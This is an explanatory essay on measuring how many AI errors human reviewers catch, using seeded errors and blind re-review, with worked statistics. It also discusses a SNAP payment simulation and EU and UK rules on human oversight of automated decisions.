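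Reviewers also need a practical way to disagree with the AI. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes a hypothetical AI that sorts students' requests for support and drafts replies. If staff can approve a draft with one click but need several steps or a written justification to reject it, the workflow encourages approval.

### Measuring a catch rate with seeded errors

To seed errors, an organisation collects mistakes its AI has made, sorts them by kind and seriousness, and places copies among the reviewers' ordinary work. It then records whether reviewers notice each one and whether they correct it properly. Using the AI's own mistakes matters because reviewers may miss these more often than errors from other sources.

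Suppose reviewers catch 42 of 60 seeded errors, a catch rate of 70%. A different set of 60 would probably have given a slightly different result, so the designer should report a range. One standard formula for a 95% interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate (0.70), n is the number of seeded errors (60) and z is 1.96. The result is roughly 57% to 80%. If reviewers see 1,000 real errors a year, they would miss about 300 at the observed rate, but the true number could be anywhere from about 200 to 425. The test is still informative, because it rules out a claim that reviewers catch 90%.

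Narrowing the range to about five percentage points either side would take roughly 320 seeded errors. Even a score of 60 out of 60 would be compatible with a true catch rate of 94%. The formula also treats the 60 results as independent, so it understates the uncertainty if only six reviewers took part and they differ widely in ability.

An average of 70% could also include a much lower catch rate for dangerous errors. If 40 of the seeded errors were minor and 20 dangerous, reviewers might have caught 34 of the minor ones (85%) and 8 of the dangerous ones (40%). With only 20 dangerous errors, the interval for that 40% would run from 22% to 61%. An organisation that can seed only a limited number of errors should therefore choose mostly those that would do the most harm.

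### When seeding goes wrong

Seeded errors are misleading if they are easier to spot than real ones. An invented drug name or a paragraph in a different style may stand out more than the AI's own mistakes. One test is to mix seeded and real errors and ask people who have seen neither to sort them. If they do much better than chance, the seeded errors are not realistic enough.

Reviewers can also learn to recognise seeds they have seen before. An organisation can check for this by comparing catch rates for old and new seeds. If reviewers catch 85% of the old seeds and 60% of the new ones, 60% is the better estimate of their catch rate.

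Seeding also changes the work it measures. If 1% of 10,000 items a month are wrong, adding 60 seeded errors raises the error rate to about 1.6%, which may make reviewers slightly more alert. Reviewers who know their employer is testing them may also take more care. If so, the measured detection rate applies only while seeding continues.

That extra alertness may be worth having. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on an AI and how much reliance is justified. Reliance can grow through repeated satisfactory use, while severe failures may be too rare to correct it. Telling reviewers about each seeded error they missed would give them some experience of failure before a real one does harm.

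The most serious danger is that a seeded error takes effect. If reviewers miss 18 of 60 seeds a month and the procedure for withdrawing missed seeds fails 1% of the time, about two seeded errors a year will take effect. That might be tolerable for product descriptions but not for prescriptions. Fictional patients or old cases avoid the problem because nobody can receive the wrong treatment. The radiologists who missed 30% of the cancers added to their hospital workload were reading old scans.

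For more than twenty years, airport security has used a version of seeding called threat image projection. Software in the X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button on spotting a threat. If the threat was artificial, the machine reports this and removes it from the image so that the screener can check the real bag. The machine also reports when the screener misses an artificial threat. The projected object is never in the bag, so missing it lets no weapon through.

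The method tests screeners during ordinary work and produces a detection rate for each one. As with other seeding, a projected object can look pasted in, and screeners can learn the pictures in the library. The method also tests only whether screeners spot a threat on the screen. Airports need covert tests, in which an inspector carries a dummy weapon through the checkpoint, to find out whether staff then search the bag and find the weapon.

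### Re-reviewing what reviewers approved

A designer can seed only the kinds of errors they have thought of. To find other kinds, a second person can review a random sample of approved items without knowing what the first reviewer decided. Including some items that the first reviewer changed keeps the second person from assuming that everything was approved, and also provides an estimate of false corrections.

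Suppose reviewers check 10,000 outputs, correctly repair 200 and approve the other 9,800. A re-review of 500 approved outputs finds errors in ten, or 2%. That suggests about 196 errors among all the approved outputs, so the reviewers caught about 200 of 396 errors, or 51%. Because this estimate depends on only ten errors, the true share caught could be from about 36% to 65%.

The second reviewer will also miss some errors. If they find only 70% of those in the sample, the estimate will be about 280 missed errors and a catch rate of 42%. Re-review therefore tends to make the first reviewers look better than they are, especially if the same errors are hard for both the first and second reviewers to spot. More time helps, though less than better evidence does. In another court case that Hopkins describes, lawyers found 39 discrepancies in AI-generated transcripts by comparing them with an independent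 transcript they had obtained.

The food assistance programme SNAP already re-reviews its payments in this way. Chohlas-Wood explains that state auditors examine a random sample of cases each month, interviewing the recipients again and collecting new information about their circumstances. The auditors can therefore find undisclosed income and other errors that a second reading of the same file would miss.

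### Records that look like proof of detection

Organisations often have figures on overrides, approvals and reviewing time because their software collects them automatically. None of these figures shows how many errors reviewers catch.

An override rate reflects both the AI's mistakes and the reviewers'. In Chohlas-Wood's main simulation, 80 of every 100 flags point to a real error, and reviewers correct 64 of these. They dismiss the other 36 flags, 16 of which are right. The override rate would also be 36% if a less accurate program got only 64 flags in 100 right and reviewers corrected every real error it flagged.

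An approval log can record a review that had no effect. A Florida lawyer told an appeal court that he had found fabricated authorities in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version, but the court received the uncorrected draft. A log of his review would have shown a careful check. Hopkins recommends tying each approval to a specific version of the document. Software could then block any other version from being sent.

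Time per item can mislead in both directions. The students who inspected circuit boards after a robot took about as long as those who worked alone, but they found fewer of the unmarked defects. The English radiologists who sped up as they read showed no measurable loss in detection. Very short times are still a useful warning, since an average of two seconds for a ten-page document shows that nobody read it, but longer times are weak evidence that reviewers caught the errors.

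### How an assumed correction rate changes the result

Under a 2025 US law, states with a SNAP payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay at least 5% of the cost of their benefits from October 2027. For some states, that could be hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more. In Chohlas-Wood's data, 26 states and the District of Columbia start with error rates of 6% or more. The November 2026 simulation tests how many of these 27 could get below 6% by checking cases before payment.

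Nobody has measured the 80% correction rate that the main version assumes, so Chohlas-Wood also tried 60% and 100%.

| Flagged errors that reviewers correct (assumed) | Detectable errors corrected if staff check every flag | Jurisdictions below 6%, AI flags only | Jurisdictions below 6%, flags and risk scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 17 of 27 | 24 of 27 |
| 80% | 64% | 19 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
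| 100% | 80% | 21 of 27 | 27 of 27 |

At all three rates, combining flags with risk scores still costs less than using risk scores alone in most places where both methods work. For an individual state, however, the assumed rate can determine whether it pays the penalty. Three jurisdictions would avoid the penalty with perfect reviewers but not at the 60% rate.

In the combined system, weak human correction does slightly more damage than weak AI detection. If the AI flags 60% of detectable errors and reviewers correct 80% of those flagged, 25 jurisdictions get below the limit, compared with 24 if the AI flags 80% and reviewers correct 60%. This is because a case with no flag can still get an ordinary review later, whereas reviewers who have checked a flag don't search that case again.

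The estimated saving is more sensitive to another assumption about people. Without flags, reviewers must search part of a case for errors, and the main simulation assumes that they succeed half of the time. Under that assumption, risk-based review alone costs seven times as much as the combined method, but it would cost only 2.8 times as much if the search succeeded 80% of the time. A state could measure both rates in a pilot before buying the AI.

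The simulation also didn't include any correction rate below 60% for flagged errors. Physicians reviewing AI-drafted replies caught only about a third of the errors, though they had no flags. Caseworkers who see a specific discrepancy beside the evidence should do better, but the pilot would have to measure how much better.

### What the law asks for

European and British law sets conditions for human oversight, but the main provisions don't require reviewers to catch a minimum share of errors. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many uses in recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. The consolidated text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret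 and override its output, and stop it.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

These duties are not yet in force. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

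Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Adding a person does not automatically exempt a decision. EU data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

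The EU's highest court, the CJEU, widened the rule in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A woman had been unable to get a loan after SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to the judgment, as quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*.

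The ruling stops a company from avoiding Article 22 just by leaving the last step to somebody else. But how strongly a decision depends on a score doesn't show how many wrong scores the decision-maker catches. If a score is right 98% of the time and a bank follows it in 98% of cases, the 2% the bank rejects could include all of the wrong scores or none of them.

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026. People affected by a significant, solely automated decision now have the right to receive information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. The ICO, the data protection regulator, explains this test in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), its guidance on automated decision-making.

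The ICO's draft guidance says that a reviewer should be trained, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the decision. The review must come before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Occasional spot checks do not make a process meaningfully human, because they leave some decisions unchecked. The organisation should also keep a record of how a human was involved. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, lists the final version of the guidance as forthcoming.

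The British draft covers reach, timing and authority well. But an organisation could appear to meet each criterion while its reviewers caught only a third of the AI's errors. Spot checks can help measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, though they cannot replace the review itself.

### Do oversight rules legitimise weak systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies can therefore do harm by creating a false sense of security, making faulty algorithms look acceptable, and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the results.

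British law supports this concern because it gives organisations an incentive to add a reviewer. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) points out that the new safeguards don't apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the outcome. An organisation that adds a reviewer therefore no longer has to offer those safeguards, such as the right to contest the decision. If the reviewer has authority but misses most errors, the person affected may be worse off than under a fully automated system with a good appeal process. The ICO (2026) also reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

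The AI Act's duty on automation bias has a related weakness. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on the companies that supply AI and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Awareness of the bias may also do little by itself, since training in how to evaluate AI output did not protect the physicians in Pakistan from faulty suggestions.

There is still a good case for keeping the rules. Reviewers can't correct anything without authority, information and time, and the law gives organisations a reason to provide them. After complaints from 171 French drivers, the Dutch regulator fined Uber about €825 million, partly for breaching Article 22. It found that Uber had deactivated accounts without human involvement. Uber is appealing, and told Reuters, in a story carried by Euronext, that its policies include human reviews and opportunities to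 dispute suspensions. Without a legal requirement, Uber might have faced no consequences for any gap between those policies and its practice.

Repealing the rules would also not make a faulty algorithm more accurate. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies justify using one at all, show empirical evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval. Seeded errors and blind re-review could supply part of that evidence. But an organisation that had to report its catch rate would have a reason to seed errors that are easy to catch, so a regulator or independent auditor would need to select them.
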